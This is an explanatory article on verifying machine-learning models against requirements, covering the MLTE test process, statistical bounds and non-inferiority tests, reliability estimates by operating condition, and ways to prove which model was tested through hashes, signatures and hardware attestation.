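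### Testing against a baseline, then in the system

Developers rarely know at the start how well a model can perform, so MLTE divides testing into two phases with a negotiation before each. In the first negotiation, the developers and the people who need the model agree on a goal, a metric and a baseline. In the negotiation card's example, which is about matching voices in recordings, the metric is accuracy above 90% and the baseline is human accuracy of about 60%.

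The first phase, originally called internal model testing, is called initial model testing in the newer process description. The team runs a short test suite. If the model doesn't beat the baseline, the team checks whether anything on the card needs to change, retrains the model and tests it again. Passing this phase shows only that the model is worth testing further. For example, a voice model with 70% accuracy would beat the baseline and could move on, although it would be far from the 90% goal.

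The second phase, system-dependent model testing, works the same way but with a much longer test suite. Before it starts, the team negotiates again and uses quality attribute scenarios to add what the rest of the system needs. Maffey and colleagues give the example of a model that is accurate enough but too slow for production. Without this phase, engineers might discover the problem only when they try to install the model. In the garden, the corresponding test runs the model on one of the cheap devices that visitors borrow and checks its use of processor, memory and disk space against fixed limits.

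In MLTE's process, stakeholders who aren't satisfied with the results go back to negotiating whether the requirements are realistic. If they aren't, the team should change them, but this step also allows a team to loosen a limit until the model passes. To guard against this, the team can record the old limit next to the new one, with the reason for the change, so that whoever approves the model can judge the reason. Repeated testing on the same data also tends to make a model look better than it is, so the final test needs data that the developers haven't used before.

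### Reusing tests

The documentation for version 2.6.0 includes a test catalog, which the 2023 prototype lacked. Developers can search it for test code by quality attribute and contribute their own. One sample entry tests whether a system logs an error when it receives images unlike those it should expect. The samples are for reference, and MLTE's developers want each organisation to build its own catalog over time. A catalog should save work, especially for developers who have only ever tested accuracy. But they can also easily copy a limit along with the code, and a limit that suits a flower guide may be much too loose for a medical device.

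A team can also use a saved test suite for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after changing the model to see whether anything has become worse. Lewis proposes that defence contractors hand over their tests with the model, so that government testers can rerun them and add more instead of starting without knowing what the contractor tested.

MLTE is under active development. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists six releases from version 2.0.0 in May 2025 to version 2.5.0 in February 2026, and MLTE has since reached version 2.7.0. Its package description, process description and user guide don't mention any feature designed for language models. A team could still use MLTE to test one, because it can record the output of any function, including one that grades a chatbot's answers. But the team would have to decide what counts as a good answer and how many phrasings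 of each question to try. If the garden added a chatbot that told visitors which berries were safe to eat, making those decisions would take most of the team's effort.

### Experiment trackers and model cards

Many teams already record test results in other ways. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases record how developers ran each experiment, which helps them find the best settings when they train a model hundreds of times. Deepchecks is a library of ready-made checks on a model's predictions. Maffey and colleagues object that trackers don't record how a metric relates to what the system needs, and that Deepchecks doesn't link its evidence to requirements.

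| Type of record | What it mainly contains | What connects a number to a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | How developers ran each experiment, and the results | Whatever labels the team adds |
| Deepchecks | Results of checks on the model's predictions | Whatever labels the team adds |
| Model card | Intended use, performance, evaluation data and limitations | The reader's own judgement |
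| MLTE | Scenarios, test cases, limits, evidence and a report | The scenario's identifier in the test case, if the team fills it in |

Model cards have no particular place for requirements, though many include thresholds that can look like them. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* lists "decision thresholds" among the metrics in a model card. A decision threshold is the score at which a model acts, such as the alert score of 29 for the sepsis model in Oregon. That score is different from the hospital's requirement that one in five alerts should be a real case.

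The criticism of trackers comes from the people who built MLTE and dates from 2023. A disciplined team could get much of the same benefit by labelling each run in its tracker with a requirement number and storing the requirement's limit in a shared document. MLTE's advantage is that it provides a standard place for this information and prompts the team to discuss it. Developers still need a tracker to compare training runs. The two work well together if the tracker holds the experiments and MLTE holds the tests used to decide whether to accept the model.

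### Evidence that the process works

There is little evidence so far that using MLTE leads to better models or better decisions. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated it empirically when they introduced it, though they planned to interview practitioners.

A year later, Brower-Sinning and colleagues reported that several modelling teams in one organisation had adopted MLTE. The organisation mostly builds computer vision and prediction models for systems used in the field, and many of its models had been failing during integration, testing and operations. Developers and product owners said that MLTE made data scientists think beyond model performance, helped them identify more requirements, and caught failures in testing that would otherwise have appeared in production.

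These comments are encouraging because they come from people working on a real problem. But the paper doesn't give the number of failures before and after the teams adopted MLTE, or compare them with teams that didn't. The organisation adopted the process when things were going badly, so any serious effort at testing might have helped, and some improvement might have happened anyway.

Some of the favourable feedback may also have come from the tool's own developers. The paper doesn't name the users' organisation, but it may have been AI2C. In the same year, Lewis said that AI2C had co-developed MLTE and was using it "with very positive feedback and results".

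Lewis also announced a plan to measure the benefits in defence projects. The main measure would be how long a system takes to pass all its operational tests after the government decides it is ready. This would be better evidence than general satisfaction, but the time could fall either because models arrived with fewer defects or because testers did less. A convincing study would also have to count the failures that appear after the system enters service. Lewis's team doesn't appear to have published any such measurements, and the 2026 survey by Lewis and colleagues didn't test MLTE itself.

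Public interest in the tool has been modest. Ecosyste.ms' *mlte-python* page lists 885 downloads in a month for an earlier version of the package, and 17 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. These numbers give only a rough idea of how many people use MLTE, because downloads can include those by automated systems and military teams may use copies that are not counted.

### The cost, and the temptation to test what is easy

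Maffey and colleagues call the evidence-based approach "labor-intensive", and the garden example shows why. Brower-Sinning and colleagues turn five scenarios for a hypothetical flower guide into tests. The tests require pictures grouped by garden section, three sets of blurred pictures, and three sets with one colour channel missing, because the borrowed devices sometimes lose a channel. They also require one of those devices, tools to measure three kinds of resource use on it, and a method for highlighting the parts of a picture that led to the model's answer. The negotiation card adds work because it has fields for the source, labels, access rules and policies of every data set.

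Most of that effort would probably be wasted on a flower guide. It is easier to justify when a failure would hurt someone or when many projects can share the same tests.

When tests take a lot of work to write, a team may gradually start to measure something easier instead of what it wants to know. For example, one of the same five scenarios calls for a reasonable response time on the borrowed devices, but its test requires the model to use no more than 30% of the processor. A model could stay within that limit and still take twenty seconds to name a flower. Timing the answer would be just as simple and would test the requirement directly, as in another of MLTE's examples, which limits a voice model to five seconds.

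The blur test uses a standard statistical test to compare accuracy on sharp and blurry pictures, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that accuracy is equal. With 50 pictures of each kind, a drop from 45 correct answers to 40 wouldn't be significant. If a team treated this as a pass, using a smaller test set would make it easier to pass.

The interpretability scenario is the hardest to turn into code. The garden wants the app to teach visitors which features identify a flower. The test requires the model to return a heat map of the most informative pixels with every answer. A model can pass this test even if visitors don't understand the heat map. To find out whether they learn anything, the garden would have to show the app to some visitors and ask them. MLTE can record the outcome of such a trial, but someone has to organise it, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to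 check only that the model returns a heat map.

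## How much testing supports a claim that a requirement is met

Suppose the botanical garden tests its flower app on 200 pictures and the model names 184 correctly. That is 92%, so a validator that compares the score with the required 90% records a success. But a different 200 pictures would have given a slightly different score, and a model that is right only 89% of the time would still get 184 or more in about one test out of ten, so the result is encouraging but doesn't rule out a model that falls short of the requirement.

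### Confidence bounds

To work out how much 200 pictures can show, a tester can treat each picture as the toss of a weighted coin. The model fails on each one with the same unknown probability p, and the outcome for one picture doesn't affect the next. Under this binomial model, the chance of k or fewer failures in n pictures is:

P(X ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The model failed in 16 of the garden's 200 test cases. If the true failure rate p were about 0.12, there would be a 5% chance of seeing 16 or fewer failures. Any higher rate would make that result less likely, so 12% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and 88% is the matching lower bound on accuracy. That is below the required 90%, so the test doesn't show that the model meets the requirement.

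If a team accepts models only when the lower 95% confidence bound reaches the requirement, an inadequate model has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% describes this procedure, so it isn't the probability that a particular model is good enough. That probability also depends on how good such models usually are.

With 200 pictures, the model would need 188 right answers, or 94%, for its lower bound to meet the requirement. With 650 pictures, 92% is enough. But a model whose true accuracy is 92% will score below 92% about half the time, so the garden would need roughly 1,300 pictures to have an 80% chance of passing such a model.

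The real requirement is stricter because it applies to each of the garden's ten sections. Two hundred pictures spread evenly give 20 per section, and even 20 correct out of 20 gives a lower bound of only 86%. Requiring a pass in every section also makes a good model more likely to be rejected. A model with an 80% chance of passing in each section has about an 11% chance of passing in all ten. A bad model is no more likely to be accepted, because it still has to pass in its weakest section.

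In MLTE, the correction is a small change to the validator, which should compare the lower bound, rather than the measured share, with 0.90. The team has to choose the confidence level before the test, like any other limit. For a flower guide, 184 out of 200 may be good enough anyway, and the garden could reasonably decide not to pay for more pictures. It should then record that it accepted a measured 92%, not that it showed the true share to be at least 90%.

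### The zero-failure rule

When a failure would be serious, teams often plan a test that the model passes only if it makes no mistakes at all. The arithmetic is then much simpler. A model with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below 5% for any model that breaks the limit, the tester needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

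For small p this is close to 3/p. The table also gives the number of trials for a test that allows one failure.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The detector in the warning system for taxiing pilots is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 operations. Showing directly that it meets this requirement would take nearly 15,000 complete operations without a miss, so engineers derive limits for single images and test against those instead.

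A zero-failure test often rejects models that meet the requirement. If the limit is 1%, a model that actually fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. The team has to fix the number of trials and of permitted failures in advance. If it instead starts with 299 trials and, after one failure, extends the test to 473 trials with one failure permitted, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing is then 7.6% rather than the intended 5%. If developers repair the model after a failure, they have to restart the count with new verification data. Repeated testing over many releases needs its own precautions.

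The stop-sign detector is allowed to miss the sign in at most 5% of frames, and its listed conditions form 1,728 combinations. Testing each combination with 59 images would take 101,952 images, and the detector would have to find the sign in every one. Even a detector that missed 1% of signs in every combination, a fifth of the allowed rate, would fail the test in about 770 combinations by chance.

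Changing one condition at a time requires only 16 settings and 944 images, but leaves out every combination of two difficulties. The team could also draw one random sample from all the conditions the car will meet. This would support a claim about the car's average performance, but not about its performance on a damaged sign in fog. The team has to state in the requirement which claim it needs, because the amount of testing differs about a hundredfold.

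### Frames, signs and repeated questions

All of these numbers assume independent trials, which successive video frames are not. A car that films two approaches to stop signs at 50 km/h records about 340 frames, but they show only two signs. If the detector finds the sign in every frame, that counts as two successes in two trials, and the lower bound on the share of signs it can detect is 22%. A tester who counted each frame as a trial would wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, because 340 is more than the 299 trials listed in the table.

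Statisticians estimate how much information related trials contain with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each approach, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same approach. Sixty approaches of 170 frames give 10,200 frames. These are equivalent to about 570 independent frames if ρ is 0.1, and about 120 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the detector finds a sign in every frame of an approach or in none, and the frames are equivalent to exactly 60 independent frames, the number of signs.

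The team rarely knows ρ in advance, so it is safer to count each approach to the sign as one trial and to define success by what the car must do, such as detect the sign in enough frames to stop. The same applies to ten photographs of one rose by one visitor, or to several hospital stays by one patient.

Language models raise a related problem because users may ask the same question many times and in many forms. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. For one question, a model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The benchmark's 544 prompts are grouped into families, each with four close variants of one question.

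The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Given four attempts, all five could solve every family of variants. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do with several attempts and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

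A score on one try can't predict the consistent score, because it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, independently, its chances over k attempts are:

at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success every time: pᵏ

If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each attempt, then over four attempts the chance of at least one correct answer is almost 100% and the chance that all four are correct is 89%. A second model with the same average accuracy might always get 97% of the questions right and always get the other 3% wrong, so it would answer 97% of the questions correctly four times in a row. The second model is easier to manage, because a tester can find the questions it fails and keep users away from them.

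If an automated process has 20 steps that must all be right, and each step independently succeeds 97% of the time, the process has a 54% chance of finishing without an error. A requirement for such a process should therefore set a minimum rate of consistent success, and the test should count each family of questions as one trial. The benchmark's 544 prompts form 136 families. Running each prompt ten times would reveal more about the model's consistency on those families, but it wouldn't add new ones.

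### Showing that blurry pictures do no harm

Brower-Sinning and colleagues use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test with a significance level of 0.05 for the garden's blur test. The rank-sum test can't show that the app identifies blurry pictures as often as sharp ones.

A significance test assumes that the two rates are equal and rejects this only if the data strongly contradict it, which small samples rarely do. Suppose blur cuts accuracy from 90% to 80%. With 50 pictures of each kind, the test will find a significant difference only about three times in ten, so the model will usually pass. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 pictures of each kind, a fall from 90% to 89.6% is significant, so the model fails because of a difference that no visitor would notice.

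A non-inferiority test begins with the opposite assumption, that blur does unacceptable harm, and requires the data to disprove it. The team first agrees on a margin δ, the largest drop in accuracy it can accept. If d is the measured drop and SE is its standard error, which measures how much d would vary from one test to another, the model passes when:

d + 1.645 × SE < δ

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true drop. If the margin is five percentage points, a model that gets 45 of 50 sharp pictures right and 40 of 50 blurry ones fails, because the upper bound is about 22 points and the test can't rule out a large drop. Even if the model gets 45 right in both sets, the bound is about 10 points and it still fails. If accuracy is truly 90% on both kinds, the garden needs about 445 pictures of each for an 80% chance of passing. A smaller test is now harder to pass, which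 gives the team a reason to collect enough data.

The garden can do better, because its blurred pictures are copies of sharp ones, made with the image-editing program ImageMagick. Each copy has the same flower, background and lighting as its original. The rank-sum test ignores these pairs. A paired analysis looks only at the pictures where the two answers differ in correctness. If b is the number that the model gets right only when they are sharp, and c the number it gets right only when they are blurred, then with n pairs:

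d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the model gets 450 of 500 pictures right when they are sharp and 440 right when they are blurred, with 20 right only when sharp (b) and 10 right only when blurred (c). The drop is two percentage points, and its upper bound is 3.8 points, so the model passes. Treating the same results as two unrelated sets of 500 pictures would raise the upper bound to 5.3 points, and the model would fail.

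A non-inferiority test is enough here because it isn't a problem if the model does better on blurry pictures. When a difference in either direction matters, as it may when a hospital compares error rates between two groups of patients, the team needs an equivalence test. This consists of two one-sided tests, one of whether the difference is less than δ and the other of whether it is greater than −δ. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −δ and δ.

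The garden has to decide what margin is acceptable, because a statistical test can't determine that. Choosing five points means accepting that one visitor in twenty gets a wrong name because of blur. The garden should also keep a minimum accuracy requirement, because a model that is right only half the time, with or without blur, would still be within the margin. It should also test the model on some pictures that real visitors blurred by moving the camera, since blur added by software may be easier or harder for the model.

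### Hard test cases and expected use

Good verification data often contains a much larger share of difficult cases than the model will meet in use. For example, a team looking for faults in a stop-sign detector needs images taken in bad weather as well as on clear days. If the test overrepresents bad weather, its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the detector will fail on the road.

Imagine a test with 500 clear images and 500 foggy ones. The detector misses 5 signs in clear weather and 100 in fog, so its overall failure rate in the test is 10.5%. If only 2% of the signs that the car passes are in fog, the rate to expect in use is:

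0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0138

That is a failure rate of 1.4%. If the same car moves to a coast where 20% of the signs are in fog, the rate rises to 4.8%, although the detector and its test results are unchanged. In general, if wᵢ is the share of use in condition i and λᵢ is the failure rate in that condition, the failure rate in use is λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ.

This weighting also changes which tests are most useful. In the first setting, two more misses in clear weather would raise the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, while two more in fog would raise it by less than 0.01. A team that wants to estimate the average miss rate should therefore test mostly in ordinary conditions. But the detector still misses one sign in five in fog, even though the average is 1.4%, so most safety requirements need a limit on the miss rate in each serious condition as well as on the weighted average.

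*Humanity's First Exam* is an extreme case of difficult test data. The researchers accepted a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a good way to find weaknesses, and it makes the comparison between single and consistent success more revealing. This selection also means that the 14% of cases in which the top models are inconsistent doesn't estimate the share of everyday questions on which they are unreliable.

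The weights are hard to find. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that developers normally collect balanced data because they want the model to do well on every category, and that they may not know yet how people will use it. Teams can estimate the pattern of use from records of similar products and from expert judgement, or reweight the data they have. Because the weights depend only on which inputs arrive and not on the right answers, teams can also collect new inputs without labels, which is much cheaper than collecting labelled ones. No weighting can help with a condition that is missing from the test, so if there are no images of snow, the failure rate in snow is unknown.

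### A reliability model built from small cells

Dong and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells, to estimate the probability that the model will misclassify the next random input in use. For each cell, they estimate the chance that an input will fall in it and the chance that the model will misclassify an input that does. They multiply these two estimates and add up the products for all the cells.

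The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues measure the shortest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that. They then generate random inputs inside a cell and count how many the model gets wrong. Each labelled example therefore supports many tests on slightly altered versions of it, so the result reflects whether small changes cause errors as well as whether the model is right on the original examples.

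One example of the method uses a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes that could stand for red and green signals. The model misclassified 1.8% of the ordinary test points. Across 62,500 cells, its average error was 0.30% with equal weights and 0.49% when weighted by expected use. The weighted error is higher because the model's mistakes are mostly near the boundary between the classes, where points are also most common.

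The weighted estimate is less than a third of the ordinary test error, and a safety reviewer should ask why before using the lower number. One possible reason is that the method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct in cells that contain no data. If the model is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method counts its mistakes as successes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a model that performs very poorly in some regions, and they suggest asking people to label some of those cells.

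The reported confidence bound is also inconsistent with the reported variance. The bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. But the paper gives the variance as 0.000004, which means a standard deviation of 0.002, and its own formula would then put the bound at about 0.9%. The reported bound is right only if the values listed as variances are actually standard deviations.

Images are much harder to handle than points on a square. For a simulated underwater robot, the researchers had to compress each image from 196,608 numbers to eight before they could estimate which images were likely. They could test only a sample of the cells. They treated the uncertainty from the compression and from the tests within each cell as negligible. They also assumed that the errors in different cells' estimates were independent, which they admit is hard to justify.

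Even so, the method can reveal a trade-off that an accuracy score would not show. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the model, made the underwater robot's model more reliable by this measure. On a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can cancel the benefit. The method is more convincing for comparing two versions of a model than for proving that one fails less than 0.5% of the time.

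### Keeping the uncertainty with the result

A team can also carry its uncertainty forward explicitly instead of reducing each test to a pass or a single rate. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, do this with subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps a separate value for what the evidence leaves open. After r successes and s failures, the usual version gives:

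belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three add up to 1. The uncertainty is 1 when there is no data and shrinks as results come in. To get an expected success rate, the method divides the uncertain part according to a starting guess, often 0.5. Burton and colleagues use such opinions to describe both the model's properties and the evidence for them, then combine the opinions to judge how confident one can be that a safety requirement is met.

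In earlier experiments, Herd and Burton (2024) found that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate a model's performance. In an example from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation where Herd works, a model has a measured recall of 98%. Allowing for measurement uncertainty gives a conservative estimate of 96%, about what the binomial bound gives for 294 objects found out of 300. Also accounting for the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence scores match how often it is right, lowers the estimate to about 95%.

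The first reduction follows from the limited evidence. The second is more debatable, because a badly calibrated detector still finds the same objects at a fixed cutoff. Herd and Burton argue that calibration can affect how one should judge a safety requirement, and poor calibration is a good reason to be suspicious of a model, so the extra percentage point is better understood as a precaution than as a correction to the measured recall.

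### CUBICS

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) combined subjective logic with expected-use weighting. Their method divides the operating domain into situations, such as "rainy, at night", and assigns each one an opinion about the model and an opinion about how often the situation occurs. It uses both sets of opinions to calculate an overall result. When it is unclear which situation new data came from, the method divides the data among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that a failure happened in rain, the method counts 0.8 of a failure for rain.

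The researchers first tried the method on a simulated component with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 trials, the estimates had moved close to the true rates, and remained less certain for the rare situations. They then applied it to YOLOv12, an object detector, on road images from the BDD100K data set. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
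|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The combined recall of 65% is almost the same as the recall on clear days, even though the detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting use in those conditions or collecting more data. They class this as a situation where recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is high, which is too generous. If the 22 people are independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on recall is 42%, far below the detector's usual performance. The trials may not be independent, however, because several of those people may have been in the same picture. Herd and colleagues note that failures can also cluster within a situation,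 for example among people in dark clothes at night.

When the method combined the situations into one result, the expected recall was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times higher than in the pooled calculation. Across the four kinds of object the paper reports, the ratio ranged from 15 to 25. In the formula above, a 21-fold increase is equivalent to having evidence from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650, and it widens the margin of error from about half a percentage point to more than two. Some of the increase comes from the method itself, which starts every situation with uncertainty equivalent to two observations. Dividing the same data into more situations therefore raises the total uncertainty even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. For this reason, the ratio is a useful warning about pooled results, but it doesn't measure how wrong they are.

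The starting guess matters most when data is scarce. The test contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than reporting 0%, but the 0.33 comes almost entirely from the starting guess. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, changing the guess from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the expected recall from 0.22 to 0.28. On clear days, the same change makes no visible difference. Wrong weather labels can do more harm than a poor starting guess. When the researchers moved results from clear days into the foggy group, the detector soon appeared better in fog than it was.

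CUBICS also counts missing a pedestrian just in front of the car the same as missing one who is far away and mostly hidden, and it gives old results the same weight as new ones. Its main practical limit is the number of situations, which multiplies with every added condition, as it did for the stop-sign detector. Herd and colleagues suggest models that share information between similar situations. For the stop signs, a model with one baseline and a separate effect for each change in rain, fog, glare, light, damage and how much of the sign is hidden would need 16 estimates instead of 1,728. But it would assume that fog and damage don't make each other worse, so a team using it would still need to photograph some damaged signs in fog to check this.

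## Proving which model was tested, and how

The garden's calculation assumes that the model named in the record gave the recorded answers on the 200 pictures, and that those pictures were the whole test. An outside reviewer can't check either assumption from the score.

### How a stored result can mislead

The test result may belong to a different model, for example because someone retrained the model without changing its version name in MLTE. A company that runs the model for others on its own servers may also have a reason to switch it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money by secretly running something other than the advertised language model, such as a smaller model, a more heavily compressed copy, or one that reads less of the user's text.

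Someone may also have changed the data. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. An employee could alter a score after the model produced it, or give the model a filtered copy of the application. Similarly, someone running a test could drop the hardest pictures. Some exclusions are reasonable, as in the trial in *Attestable Audits*, where the researchers skipped every prompt that was too long for the model's settings. But readers need to know about exclusions to interpret the score.

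Selective reporting is harder to detect because every file is genuine. Suppose an inadequate flower model has a one-in-ten chance of getting a misleadingly good score on any one test. If the team runs five tests, each on fresh pictures, and reports only the best result, there is about a 40% chance that the reported score will be misleadingly good.

The test may also have run under different conditions from those described. Language models usually calculate with rounded numbers, and Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the results change with the software routine, the number of requests handled together and the order of the additions. One different word early in a reply can change everything after it, so two honest testers can get different replies from the same model. Without a description of the test environment, a reviewer can't tell whether a difference comes from these conditions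 or from dishonesty.

### What the record should contain

| Field | Contents | Problem it helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash (digital fingerprint) of every file the test loaded | The result belongs to another version |
| Test data | A hash of the inputs and correct answers, and a list of exclusions | Someone changed or dropped test cases |
| Test code | A hash of the code that runs the model and scores its answers | Someone changed the scoring |
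| Settings | Prompt wording, random seed, decision threshold, length limits | The model ran differently from how it will run in use |
| Environment | Hardware, software versions, compiler settings | Nobody else can reproduce the result |
| Time | When the team fixed the test plan, and when it got the result | The team chose the limit after seeing the score |
| Signer | The person or machine that vouches for the record | Nobody is answerable for it |

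The record also needs the result itself, preferably with the model's individual answers, and the identifier of the requirement that the test addresses.

Bicakci keeps two hashes of each grant application, one of the original file and one of the cleaned text that the model reads. Cleaning removes hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model, and lists anything suspicious. A hospital that converts patient records before a test could do the same, so a reviewer could check whether the conversion lost anything.

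### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash, and guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A hospital can publish the hash of its test data without revealing any patient's record. An auditor who is later shown the data can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed.

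A model often consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual solution, a manifest that lists each file's path and hash. The publisher computes a hash of the content and signs it with a private key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, a user who downloads the model recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since.

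Private keys are a nuisance to manage because people lose or leak them. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, uses short-lived credentials instead. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes the process. The signer logs in through an existing account, such as one with Google or GitHub. A certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate for one signing, which the signer applies to the file. A public log then records the event. The log is append-only, so its operator can't remove or change old entries without others being able to notice.

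A team can use a public, append-only log to make selective reporting harder. Before the test, it logs the hashes of the model, data and code, together with the limit the model has to meet. It can't change the limit afterwards, and anyone can see if it logged five test plans but published only one result. The team could still try the test privately first and log only a test that it expects to pass. To prevent that, someone else has to hold the verification data and release it once.

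### How model signing works in practice

Software developers already sign records of how they build their programs. The in-toto framework treats production as a series of signed steps. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), each in-toto statement contains one or more subjects, a type of claim and the claim's contents. SLSA uses this format for build records, which *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says cover the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of all the build's inputs. A model test can be recorded in the same form by treating the test server as the builder, the test code as the instructions, and the model and data as the inputs.

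Signing the models themselves is a more recent practice. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced in April 2025 that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, had released version 1.0 of a library for signing models of any type or size. A specification followed in June, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signs a model automatically when its developer uploads it.

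These signatures often cover a different file from the one people run. Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, which are the model's learned numbers. Many users run a quantised copy, with the weights rounded to a few bits each so that the model fits on a smaller computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantisation and get an identical file. By comparison, more than 96% of the software packages in one version of the Debian operating system passed a similar test.

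The zero is partly a result of the format, which has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai also tried to re-create the compressed files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. None of the main 4-bit files matched when they used only the published information. When they added a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for rounding each part, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. So the files are mostly reproducible, but publishers leave out details needed to reproduce them.

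Signing the compressed file doesn't prove that it was compressed honestly, because a dishonest publisher can also sign a tampered copy. An exact match does prove this, but an attacker can prepare the original weights so that honest compression produces a harmful model. A team that tests a model for its own use can more simply test the compressed file it intends to deploy and record that file's hash. It then doesn't have to rely on results for the full model.

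### Letting the hardware sign the result

A tester can invent a score and sign it with a valid key. Remote attestation makes this much harder because the hardware holds the signing key. The test runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out how it works:

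1. When a program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it, m, called the measurement.
2. The program takes an input x and produces a result r.
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), and the TEE signs m and d together with a key that the program's owner can't extract.
4. A reader checks the signature against the certificate of the hardware's maker or operator, compares m with the hash of the published program, and recomputes d from x and r.

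The reader can also send a random number for the TEE to include in the signed statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

Jin and colleagues used this method to prove that an AI agent's reply had passed through a guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe or false content. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the agent's reply in 100, and the checks caught every change. These trials show that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but they did not test attacks on the hardware. Producing a statement took about a tenth of a second, and running the agent and guardrail inside the TEE made them 25% to 38% slower.

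### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* applies remote attestation to tests where the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights private, and the auditor doesn't want to share the test questions with a developer who could train the model on them.

The process begins with an optional preparation step. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of encryption keys, and signs a statement that covers the image and the public key. The developer checks this statement and sends the model, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE makes a compressed copy of the model, returns it to the developer, and publishes a signed statement with the hashes of both versions.

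For the audit, the developer and the auditor send the compressed model and the test, again encrypted, to a new TEE. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases one overall score. It then publishes an attestation in a public log. According to the paper's description, the attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. In the pseudocode, however, the TEE signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. An implementation should sign the score too, because otherwise someone could publish a different score next to a genuine attestation.

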